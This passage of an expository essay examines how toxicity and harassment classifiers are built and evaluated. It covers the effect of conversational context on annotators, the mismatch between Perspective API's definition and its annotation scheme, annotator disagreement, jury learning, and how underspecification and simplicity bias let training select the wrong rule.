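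A larger study found almost the same rate of change but mostly in the opposite direction. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared labels for 10,000 comments from news sites and found that 5.3% of the labels changed when annotators saw the parent comment. Context more often made a comment seem less toxic. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but the previous post had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

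These results are evidence against the claim that context is decisive for most messages. But the few comments that are judged differently in context can be a large share of the toxic ones. In the Wikipedia study, annotators who saw the context considered 16 comments toxic, and those who did not see it did not consider nine of them toxic. Sixteen comments are too few to support a general estimate. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because two groups of annotators would disagree about some comments even if they saw the same material.

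Context had a larger effect on tweets. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had the same pool of crowd workers label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart. The workers labeled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone and 10% when they also saw the preceding tweets, often because those tweets showed that the swearing was banter.

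Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, looked again at the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. One of the researchers judged that context had been necessary for 55% of them, that the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds for another 31%, and that the remaining 14% were unclear. If that researcher was right, only about 7% of all the tweets depended on context.

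Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) found the largest effect, in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. They asked annotators to classify 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, neutral or "counter-hate", which challenges someone else's hate. Showing the parent comment changed 38.3% of the judgements. "Found the short guy!" looked neutral alone but hateful as a reply to someone who had said that he was of average height and did not care how tall others were. Only 26% of the comments labelled counter-hate in context received that label without it. The 38.3% figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, because Yu and colleagues found their conversations by searching for hateful words, and three categories leave more room for disagreement than two. They also write in their abstract that judgements change for "most comments", but 38.3% is less than half.

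The preceding conversation is therefore decisive for a minority of public messages, and that minority is larger in heated exchanges. Annotators in these experiments were never systematically told whether the people involved were friends or how often the sender had written before, so the results don't show how much those facts matter. In Counterman's case, they mattered more than anything in the greetings.

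### How much context helps classifiers

Adding context to classifiers has had mixed results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled another 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them in context, and tried several ways of giving classifiers the parent comment. None produced a significant improvement. However, only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic. The researchers trained on 60% of the data, which included about 90 toxic comments, and few of those labels would have depended on the parent. Xenos and colleagues later found that adding the parent reduced Perspective's error only on posts where context had noticeably shifted annotators' judgements. Such posts are so rare that the benefit disappeared when averaged over the whole dataset.

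In Yu and colleagues' keyword-selected data, where more comments depended on context, adding context raised the best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.61 to 0.64. *Context Matters* (2025) tested four models on pairs of tweets and reports larger benefits, with "substantial improvements" over using the reply alone. But two of the classifiers in *ConvAbuse* (2021), which covers abuse directed at chatbots, got worse as the researchers added more of the conversation. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work and lists gains of two to six points on a 100-point F1 scale in some studies and negligible or negative effects in others.

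A worse result is consistent with the formula. Extra information can never raise the lowest possible error, but a classifier trained on limited data may end up further above that minimum because it can learn patterns from more irrelevant details.

The labels can also conceal how much context matters. If annotators never saw the conversation, a text-only classifier can match their labels closely while repeating the mistakes they made for lack of context. Menini and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets that people had labelled in isolation, and it reached an F1 of 0.89. When both the annotators and the classifier had the preceding tweets, the score was about 0.76. The gap remained after the researchers gave both datasets the same number of abusive tweets. The drop suggests that high scores on context-free labels overstate how well a classifier would do at the real task. It does not show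 that context made the classifier worse, because the researchers changed both the labels and the input.

Newer language models do not necessarily use context well either. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. Deeper replies in a discussion address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the crowd's labels showed a slight decline. Showing Haiku the parent comment increased this distortion.

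The crowd had not seen the parent comment, so some of Haiku's labels that differed from the crowd's could have been more accurate. Another of Yue's results makes this less likely. The link between toxic comments and toxic replies was stronger in labels from raters who saw the parent than in labels from raters who did not, but for all seven language models the link was weaker when the parent was included.

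### The privacy cost of context

Much of the missing information is personal. A site would have to know the relationship between sender and recipient for all 1,000 messages in the invented example, including the 700 between friends, to avoid 60 errors. It would have to keep old messages to recognise a series of unwanted ones, and it would have to work out that Counterman's accounts belonged to the same man.

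Researchers face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Yu and colleagues replaced user names with placeholders to protect the writers, which also removed any clues the names might have given about who the writers were. Menini and colleagues could recover only 38% of the abusive tweets in an older dataset, compared with 55% of the non-abusive ones. They suggested that users had deleted some of the missing tweets and that Twitter had suspended the accounts behind others. Keeping deleted messages would preserve the context but go against the wishes of people who wanted them gone.

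One way to collect less context is to look it up only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a post alone, how much the parent post would change people's judgement of it, so that moderators could skip the parent when the predicted change was small. This would probably not have helped with "Good morning sweetheart", since nothing in its wording indicates that the context matters.

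A site can also rely on the recipient, who usually knows whether the sender is a stranger and how often he has written. If she reports him, she can pass on the relevant messages, so the site doesn't have to monitor everyone else's. But this leaves the work to the person being harassed. Wang and colleagues also warn that groups can coordinate false reports, so a pile-on can include false reports against the victim.

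## How definitions and labels replace the concept

A site can learn from a recipient's report who sent a message and how often the sender had written before. The site still needs a standard for deciding whether the message is harassment, and a classifier's standard comes from a definition and a set of labels. Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service, is an unusually well documented example of how much the definition and labels can differ from the concept of harassment.

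### How toxicity came to stand for harassment

Perspective's main score measured toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". An annotator can apply this definition to a single comment without knowing who wrote it or what came before, so toxicity is much easier to measure than harassment. But toxicity and harassment only partly overlap. A man who sends his former partner a friendly greeting every day may be harassing her, even though the greetings aren't rude. A fan who calls a goalkeeper useless in a supporters' chat is being rude but isn't harassing anyone.

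Hartmann and colleagues attribute the score's wide use largely to its convenience. Perspective was free, accepted plain text, answered in a tenth of a second and returned one number between 0 and 1. Google's name gave it credibility, and once standard benchmarks included it, researchers had a reason to keep using it so that they could compare results. The review counts 50 papers that used it to measure online discourse. Some of the researchers were studying toxic language, which is what Jigsaw offered to measure. Others used a narrower "identity attack" score to study hate speech, and usually acknowledged the difference. Still others studied hate speech or political incivility using toxicity scores, without mentioning that toxicity is a different thing.

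Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. It can be polite, yet researchers have often grouped it with rudeness. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses "toxic speech" as an umbrella term for hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny, obscenity and more. It adopts Jigsaw's definition for all of them, which requires that a comment be likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition does not fit every case, since an obscene joke between friends is unlikely to make anyone leave.

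The score is still in use. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) applied it to posts and replies on X from the 2024 US presidential election. They said they measured toxicity, but presented the study as a contribution to understanding political hostility and designing content moderation.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the labels

Jigsaw's published definition counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions, so annotators could label a comment toxic either because it was rude or because they expected it to drive people away.

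Suppose an editor writes "Great edit, genius. Maybe leave this article to the grown-ups" to a friend he has traded insults with for ten years. The remark is disrespectful, but the friend will not leave, and neither will the other editors, who know them both. The remark is toxic under the annotation scheme even though it does not meet the published definition.

The two versions also give different results for some polite comments. In a discussion of a television series, someone might write, "My next comment gives away the ending, so look away if you haven't seen it." The warning is considerate, but the annotation scheme, read literally, makes it toxic because it will make people leave. A sensible annotator would probably ignore the scheme.

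The choice between "and" and "or" could greatly change how many comments are labeled toxic. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 120 are rude, 80 are likely to make people leave, and 50 are both. Under the "and" version, 50 comments are toxic, compared with 120 + 80 − 50 = 150 under the "or" version. A classifier that reproduced the "or" labels perfectly would flag three times as many comments as users would expect from the definition. Nobody has published the real figures. Jigsaw also did not document who its annotators were.

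A model can score well on benchmarks despite this problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the scheme, not that the scheme measures what the definition describes.

### Do toxic comments make people leave?

The second half of the definition is a claim about how readers behave, so it can be checked. Hartmann and colleagues cite three studies that count against it. In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and the participants then spent less time on the platforms and viewed less content. Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski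 and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger reply trees than other conversations.

The experiment is the best of this evidence because the researchers changed the content themselves. In the other two studies, a divisive topic could have produced both the hostility and the activity. But even the experiment measured how long people used a platform, whereas Jigsaw's definition is about leaving a discussion. If a toxic comment makes five readers in a hundred leave, who may well include the person it was aimed at, but keeps thirty others there to argue or watch, activity will still rise.

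The studies do show that toxic comments have no single typical effect on everyone. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text. The definition's wording also varies. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) defines toxic language as likely to make "someone" leave, while the version quoted above uses "people". If five readers in a hundred leave, a comment easily meets the first wording but perhaps not the second. An annotator who tries to predict a comment's effect also has to decide whether to imagine a nervous newcomer or a thick-skinned regular.

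### A test against political incivility

Substituting one construct for another matters most when researchers draw conclusions from the scores. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) applied a classifier they called "validated" to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and reported that incivility rose 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure something else without acknowledging the mismatch.

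Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with people's judgements of whether the tweets were uncivil. The highest F1 they obtained at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is calculated from precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that both are 0.33, so that two thirds of the flagged tweets are civil and two thirds of the uncivil tweets are missed. It could also mean a recall of 0.94 with a precision of 0.2. The researchers tried every threshold, so a bad choice of threshold can't explain the low score.

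How poor a score of 0.33 is depends also on how common incivility was. A program that flags every tweet has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of tweets that are uncivil. If that share were 20%, the program would score 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33, and Perspective would have done no better than flagging everything. If it were 2%, the program would score only 0.04, and Perspective's result would be weak but much better than flagging everything.

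This does not by itself disprove the 23% rise. A measure that is often wrong about single tweets can still track an average over more than a million of them if its errors stay about the same from year to year. But if politicians began to swear more while their contempt for opponents stayed constant, toxicity scores would rise without any rise in incivility. Ruling this out would require comparing the scores with human judgements separately for early and late years.

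The human judgements used as a standard for incivility also vary. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025), an article in *The Journal of Politics*, argues that people perceive the same insults and ridicule differently in different situations. Perspective's F1 on the same tweets might therefore have been higher or lower if another group of coders had labelled them.

### The same names for different constructs

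Research datasets have similar problems with names. Rezvan and colleagues counted a tweet as harassing only if its language was offensive, Bastidas and colleagues counted a post if a minority of raters considered it harassing, and Wulczyn and colleagues asked about harassment and personal attacks in a single question. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* describes annotation schemes for news comment datasets as varied and typically tailored to each use. Garg and colleagues add that researchers use different and sometimes misleading terms for equivalent categories, so datasets with different names may also measure the same thing.

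A model that perfectly detects the construct it was trained on can still score poorly on a dataset that defines the same label differently. Suppose "abusive" means rude in the training dataset and hostile to a protected group in the test dataset. Of the 1,000 comments in the test dataset, 100 are rude, 40 are hostile to a protected group and 30 are both. A model that detects rudeness perfectly will flag the 100 rude comments. Against the test labels, its precision is 30/100 = 0.30, its recall is 30/40 = 0.75 and its F1 is 0.43. These scores are low entirely because the two definitions differ.

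Real tests are harder to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected antisemitism "only at a very basic level" in a study by Mihaljević and Steffen (2022). They also cite Tonneau and colleagues (2025), who tested hate speech detection in real-world settings. Perspective did very poorly, as one might expect of a toxicity model. Academic models built to detect hate speech did even worse, so training on data labeled as hate speech was evidently not enough.

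The kind of text may explain part of this. Garg and colleagues estimate that no more than 3% of tweets are harmful, so researchers often find examples by searching for particular words or topics, which produces datasets that do not resemble ordinary traffic. In one experiment that the survey reviews, the source of the text affected a dataset's quality more than the sampling method did. When a model is applied to a new dataset, the construct and the kind of text usually both change, so researchers cannot tell which change caused a drop in F1.

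### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Once researchers have chosen a construct and a set of categories, they write guidelines for annotators on how to apply them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide at this stage what they want the labels for. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own view, while under prescriptive guidelines they apply a rule whether or not they agree with it.

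To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 tweets. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and gave them detailed guidelines. The third group received the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

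| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. If Pₒ is the observed rate at which pairs of annotators agree, and Pₑ is the rate expected from how often they use each label, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In the first group, annotators agreed 73.9% of the time, but chance agreement was also high because one label was much more common than the other. Based on the published figures, annotators choosing labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or about 0.20.

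Giving annotators a short definition did not improve agreement compared with asking them what they felt. The first and third groups also did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues suggest that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. If so, a one-sentence definition like Jigsaw's may have little effect on how annotators label difficult comments.

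The experiment tested only one rule on 200 tweets, but the difference was large enough to be hard to dismiss. The result is evidence that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, which is what a company with a content policy needs. Röttger and colleagues mention that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long. Someone studying public opinion would instead need a question that asks annotators for their own opinions. A bare question such as "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" suits neither purpose well, because it supplies no rule and does not clearly ask for an opinion.

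High agreement does not show that the rule is good. If the guidelines told annotators to count a tweet as hateful only when it contained a slur, kappa would be close to 1, but politely worded hatred would be labelled as not hateful. Guidelines also have gaps, where annotators have to use their own judgement. And whoever writes them must choose one view of hate speech to impose on everyone, which may exclude the people hate speech affects most. However, others can challenge that choice because it is written down, and disagreement between annotators is useful because it indicates either that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule needs work.

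Descriptive labels are harder to check because two annotators who disagree may hold different beliefs, or one may have clicked the wrong button. The labels also represent a population only if enough people from it judge each comment. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues (2021) that collected labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples.

### How annotators' identity and beliefs affect labels

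If annotators rely on their own views, the labels depend on who the annotators are. Among the studies that Röttger and colleagues review, Sap and colleagues (2019, 2021) found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, a pattern that models can learn. Kumar and colleagues (2021) found that young adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared eight countries and found large differences over sexually explicit language but almost none over support for mass murder, which people in every country considered very harmful.

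Annotators' experience and political commitments also affect how they label. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which feminists, antiracism activists and amateurs labelled differently from one another. Experts do not always agree either. In another study the paper cites, moderators of the same popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

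A person's demographic group is a poor guide to what that person thinks. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* tested adjusting the threshold of an existing classifier to suit a site's users. Choosing a threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each individual improved it by 86%. Recruiting more varied annotators would add missing views, but a single annotator can't represent everyone who shares her age or ethnicity.

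### What a majority label hides

Researchers usually keep the label that most annotators gave a comment. Suppose that ten people label each of 1,000 comments. Eight of the people speak with the local accent and two with a foreign one. All ten agree on 900 of the comments and label 50 of those as harassment. The other 100 comments mock foreign accents. The eight find these harmless and the two find them harassing, so the majority label for all 100 is "not harassment".

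A classifier that matched every majority label would have a reported accuracy of 100%, but it would agree with 9,800 of the 10,000 individual judgements, or 98%. The two annotators with foreign accents would consider 150 comments harassing, and the classifier would flag only 50 of them. Its recall for the people these comments target would be one third, which readers could not tell from the reported accuracy.

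Such disputes are common among comments that might be abusive. Gordon and colleagues describe a dataset of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all annotators did so for only 1.3%. At least one annotator therefore disagreed on about three quarters of the tweets that the majority called hate speech. Overall agreement was high because most of the tweets were obviously not hate speech.

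Some dissent is only carelessness, so comparing a classifier with every individual judgement would be too harsh. Gordon and colleagues tried to separate lasting opinions from slips by using a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, in which some annotators had unknowingly or otherwise judged the same comment more than once. Let p be the probability that an annotator gives an answer other than her usual one. She contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a slip, which happens at the rate

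r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments on which annotators were split about six to four, r was 0.291, which gives p ≈ 0.176. If 60% of the annotators called such a comment toxic, the estimated share whose usual answer is "toxic" is

(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

The split changes from 60–40 to about 65–35. Slips account for a little of the disagreement on these comments, but most of it remains.

The researchers then tested a popular model from a public competition against these estimated opinions. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against individual opinions (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50, which means it flagged only half of the comments that an individual annotator considered toxic.

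A better model would not have helped much, because a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority label also had an ROC AUC of 0.73. The same classifier reached an accuracy of 91% on pictures of everyday objects and 99.7% on choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word, so the problem is much smaller where people mostly agree.

Gordon and colleagues call the imaginary classifier's results the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of the other measures. A classifier that flagged more comments would have higher recall and lower precision, and one that returned the share of votes instead of yes or no could rank comments more finely. The estimate also depends on how one identifies slips. A second method, which infers them from patterns across annotators, raised the imaginary classifier's ROC AUC to 0.81, still well below the 0.97 that the real model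 scored against majority labels.

### Predicting how opinions divide

One way to keep the minority view is to train the model on vote shares, as Wulczyn and colleagues did. If four of ten annotators call the remark about the grown-ups an attack, it then scores about 0.4. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective report this kind of score.

Perspective's own score did not have this meaning, although it is easy to read a number between 0 and 1 that way. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic. The way the scores were scaled may explain some of the gap. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half of the comments were toxic. In such a collection, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds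 of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 5% of the comments on a site are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of about 32%.

Even if a score correctly predicted how opinion divides, the site would still have to decide whether to remove the remark or leave it up, and a score of 0.4 does not determine which. Gordon and colleagues note that a model could predict every division of opinion perfectly and still produce decisions that many users reject.

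The share of votes also does not show who cast them. Suppose that 40% of a site's annotators are women. One comment draws objections from 40% of the women and 40% of the men, while another draws objections from all of the women and none of the men. Both comments score 0.4, but the site might reasonably treat the second as a sign that it is failing a particular group of users.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

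*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the developer explicitly choose whose views the classifier follows. The model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, with a set number of seats for each ethnic group. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines these into a verdict. The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. For example, women can fill more of the seats when the comment is about women.

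The model's predictions for individual annotators were wrong by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. The standard classifier was less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The new model's errors for these groups were 0.62 and 0.65. A version given only the annotators' group memberships had an average error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which again suggests that individuals differ a great deal within their groups.

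The researchers also asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the results. White people held 74% of the annotators' places in the original dataset. In the moderators' juries, people who were not White held roughly three quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share in the dataset. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed 14% of its decisions.

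The 14% shows that the choice of judges makes a practical difference, but not that the new decisions were better. The form the moderators filled in may also have influenced how they assigned seats. It offered seven racial categories, one of which was White, so an even spread across them would have given about 86% of the seats to people who were not White.

Jury learning includes a test of how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition, which searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the model predicts a rating of 0.8 from established editors and 1.7 from newcomers. With ten established editors and two newcomers, the average is (10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.7) / 12 = 0.95, and the comment stays up. If one more newcomer replaces an established editor, the average is 1.025 and the comment comes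 down.

Each juror is only a prediction of how someone who has never seen the comment would judge it. The method doesn't simulate the discussion real jurors have, or let anyone ask who sent the comment. It also requires a dataset with enough annotators from the relevant groups, and the developer must know which characteristics matter. For example, if a site records only age and race, the developer can't reserve jury seats for newcomers.

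The site must also decide who may choose the jury. An owner who disliked the first verdict on the remark about the grown-ups could reverse it by replacing one editor with a newcomer. Jury learning would leave a record of the swap, but the owner, the moderators and the newcomers could each claim the right to change the jury.

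## How training selects one rule among many that fit the data

Once a site has decided whose judgement counts, training must turn its labelled comments into a rule. Usually many rules fit the labels about equally well. They agree on nearly all the comments the site has collected but disagree on some it will receive later, and the labels alone give little reason to prefer one rule over another.

### Four rules with a perfect score

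Suppose a program records whether each comment contains an insult (A) and whether it contains an identity term (B), a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". In a training set of 100 comments, 40 contain both and are labeled "harassment". The other 60 contain neither and are labeled "not harassment".

Four rules reproduce these labels perfectly: flag comments with an insult, with an identity term, with both, or with at least one of the two. The rules also give identical results on the held-out comments, because those comments too contain either both features or neither.

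The site then uses the program on 100 new comments. Of these, 10 contain both an insult and an identity term, 10 contain only an insult, 20 contain only an identity term ("My brother is gay and he loved this film") and 60 contain neither. If rule A is the right one, 20 of these comments are harassment, and the rules no longer perform equally well.

| Rule | Held-out accuracy | Harassment missed | Harmless comments flagged | Errors in use |
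|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A and B | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A or B | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

There are four rules because the training set lacks two combinations, an insult alone and an identity term alone, and a rule can give either answer for each. If k combinations are missing, 2ᵏ rules fit. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a training set that covered 100 of them would leave 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit. A model's design excludes many of these rules, but seldom all but one.

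A site that wanted to catch only attacks on social groups might prefer "A and B", and rule A would then make 10 errors.

### The formal definition

D'Amour and colleagues describe the situation in general terms. A predictor f is a rule that takes an input X, here a comment, and returns an answer. The model's design fixes the set F of predictors that training can choose from. The predictive risk of f is its average loss ℓ, measured against the label Y, over examples from the source P that supplied the training data:

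R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Developers can't average the loss over every comment a source might produce, so they estimate the risk on held-out examples.

Let F* be the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This does no harm if they all behave alike in use. In the toy case, all four rules belong to F* because each has a risk of 0, but their error rates in use are 0, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20.

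A pipeline that selects a predictor only by its held-out performance cannot choose among the members of F*, because they all perform about equally well. The choice then depends on other factors, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. The right rule may be in F*, but the developer has no guarantee of getting it. D'Amour and colleagues call the choice arbitrary in this sense. It need not be random, since a pipeline could return the same wrong rule every time.

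Exact ties are rare in real data, but the definition only requires similar risk. If one training comment in 500 contained an insult without an identity term, rule B would still be 99.8% accurate. A small test can't detect differences of that size. When a classifier is about 95% accurate on 1,000 held-out comments, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so another classifier could score half a point higher by chance.

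The problem also occurs in models with only two unknown numbers. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of epidemics, in which an infected person transmits the disease at rate β and remains infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, which is 0.1 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 5, and also if β = 0.2 and D = 10. Both pairs fit data from the first weeks equally well, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second. In the researchers' simulations, some forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

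### What breaks the tie

A simple trained model shows how such details choose a rule. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

s = w_A x_A + w_B x_B

Here x_A and x_B are each 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is not. The model has no intercept (a constant added to every score), so a comment with neither feature always scores 0, which matches its label. A comment with both should score 1, so w_A + w_B must equal 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. With a threshold of 0.5, the weights (1, 0) give rule A and (0, 1) give rule B.

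One common way to break the tie is to choose the smallest weights, those that minimise w_A² + w_B². Here both are 0.5. A comment with only an insult or only an identity term then scores 0.5, so its classification depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 produces the rule "A and B", and a threshold of 0.4 produces "A or B". Both rules have 100% held-out accuracy, but "A and B" makes 10 errors in use and "A or B" makes 20.

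Suppose next that x_B is 2 whenever an identity term is present, perhaps because the program counts words and people tend to use the term twice. The weights must now satisfy w_A + 2w_B = 1, and the smallest that do are w_A = 0.2 and w_B = 0.4. A comment with only an identity term scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a comment with only an insult scores 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the model follows rule B and makes 30 errors. If the insult had the doubled value instead, the same procedure with the same labels would yield rule A, which makes no errors.

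If the weights start at zero, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, finds the smallest weights even when developers do not specify them, as D'Amour and colleagues note for a similar model. Each step changes every weight in proportion to the remaining error and the value of its feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3), and approach (0.2, 0.4). The weight for the identity term grows twice as fast as the other, and by the time the error has vanished, the identity term accounts for most of the score.

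Neural networks usually start from random weights. If both features again have the value 1, each step changes the two weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1) and follows rule A, while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.1, 0.9) and follows rule B. In use, the first model makes no errors and the second makes 30, although both had the same data, design and held-out accuracy.

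### Simplicity bias

The choice of rule is only partly random, because neural networks favour some rules over others. They have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form, in which networks relied only on the simplest of several features that each predicted the label perfectly. This held across several network designs and training methods.

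Those experiments used artificial or partly artificial data because it is hard to define a single feature in natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, a stage of computation between the input and the output. Networks that process language have many layers, so the result supports the general idea but does not settle how those networks will behave.

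Training can also favor a feature that is no better a guide to the label than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the toy case, the insult and the identity term are equally predictive, and doubling the value of x_B makes the identity term more available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects availability with how fast a network learns a feature, and examines whether the features it learns fastest also have the most influence after training. They do in the toy case, where the identity term contributes four times as much to the score as the insult throughout training.

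*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* also reports that linear models are relatively unbiased and that adding a single hidden layer makes them rely too much on the more available feature. The toy model, though linear, is biased only because its two features always occur together. If enough training comments contained just one of them, a linear model fitted by least squares would have a single best solution, and doubling x_B would halve its weight without changing the predictions. According to the paper, a network with a hidden layer can rely more on the more available feature even when the other predicts the labels better.

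More data can sometimes overcome the preference for simple rules. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus any information needed to correct it. Suppose that rule B takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong for 2% of the training comments, while rule A is always right but takes 200 bits because people insult one another in so many ways. Correcting rule B takes about 0.14 bits per comment, so rule B gives the shorter description for up to about 1,340 comments, and rule A gives the shorter one for larger training sets. In a partly synthetic test, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks also moved from simple to complex features as the amount of training data grew.

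In the original toy case, rule B has no exceptions, so a million more comments from the same source would not make rule A the shorter description. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a consistent result from the opposite case, where simple features predicted the label only for some subgroups. The networks did not ignore the complex features in that case.

For harassment, this suggests that training is more likely to select a rule based on a single conspicuous word than one based on contempt, which people can express in many ways. Whether real classifiers give identity terms too much weight has to be tested separately.

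### Structural and underspecified failures

A classifier may rely on identity terms for either of two reasons. In the toy case, rules A and B fitted the labels equally well, and training happened to return rule B. D'Amour and colleagues call this an underspecified failure. In a structural failure, using the unintended signal improves predictions of the labels, so a model that didn't use it would score worse on held-out data.

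A small change to the toy case produces a structural failure. Of the 100 training comments, 35 now contain both features, 5 contain only an identity term, and 60 contain neither. The annotators mistakenly labelled the 5 as harassment. Rule B is still 100% accurate on these labels, but rule A is only 95%. The best-fitting rules are B and "A or B". In later use, both flag the 20 harmless comments that mention a social group. Retraining won't help, since every run that fits the labels as well as possible has the same fault.

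Even here, part of the behaviour remains underspecified, because the training data still contain no comment with only an insult. The labels do not determine whether training returns rule B, which misses the 10 such comments that arrive later, or "A or B", which catches them. A real classifier can therefore have both kinds of failure at once.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate structural failure with a system for diagnosing skin lesions. The system relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information that was not in the pictures, so the most accurate predictor on those pictures had to use the marks. The marks would be absent if the system examined patients before a doctor did.

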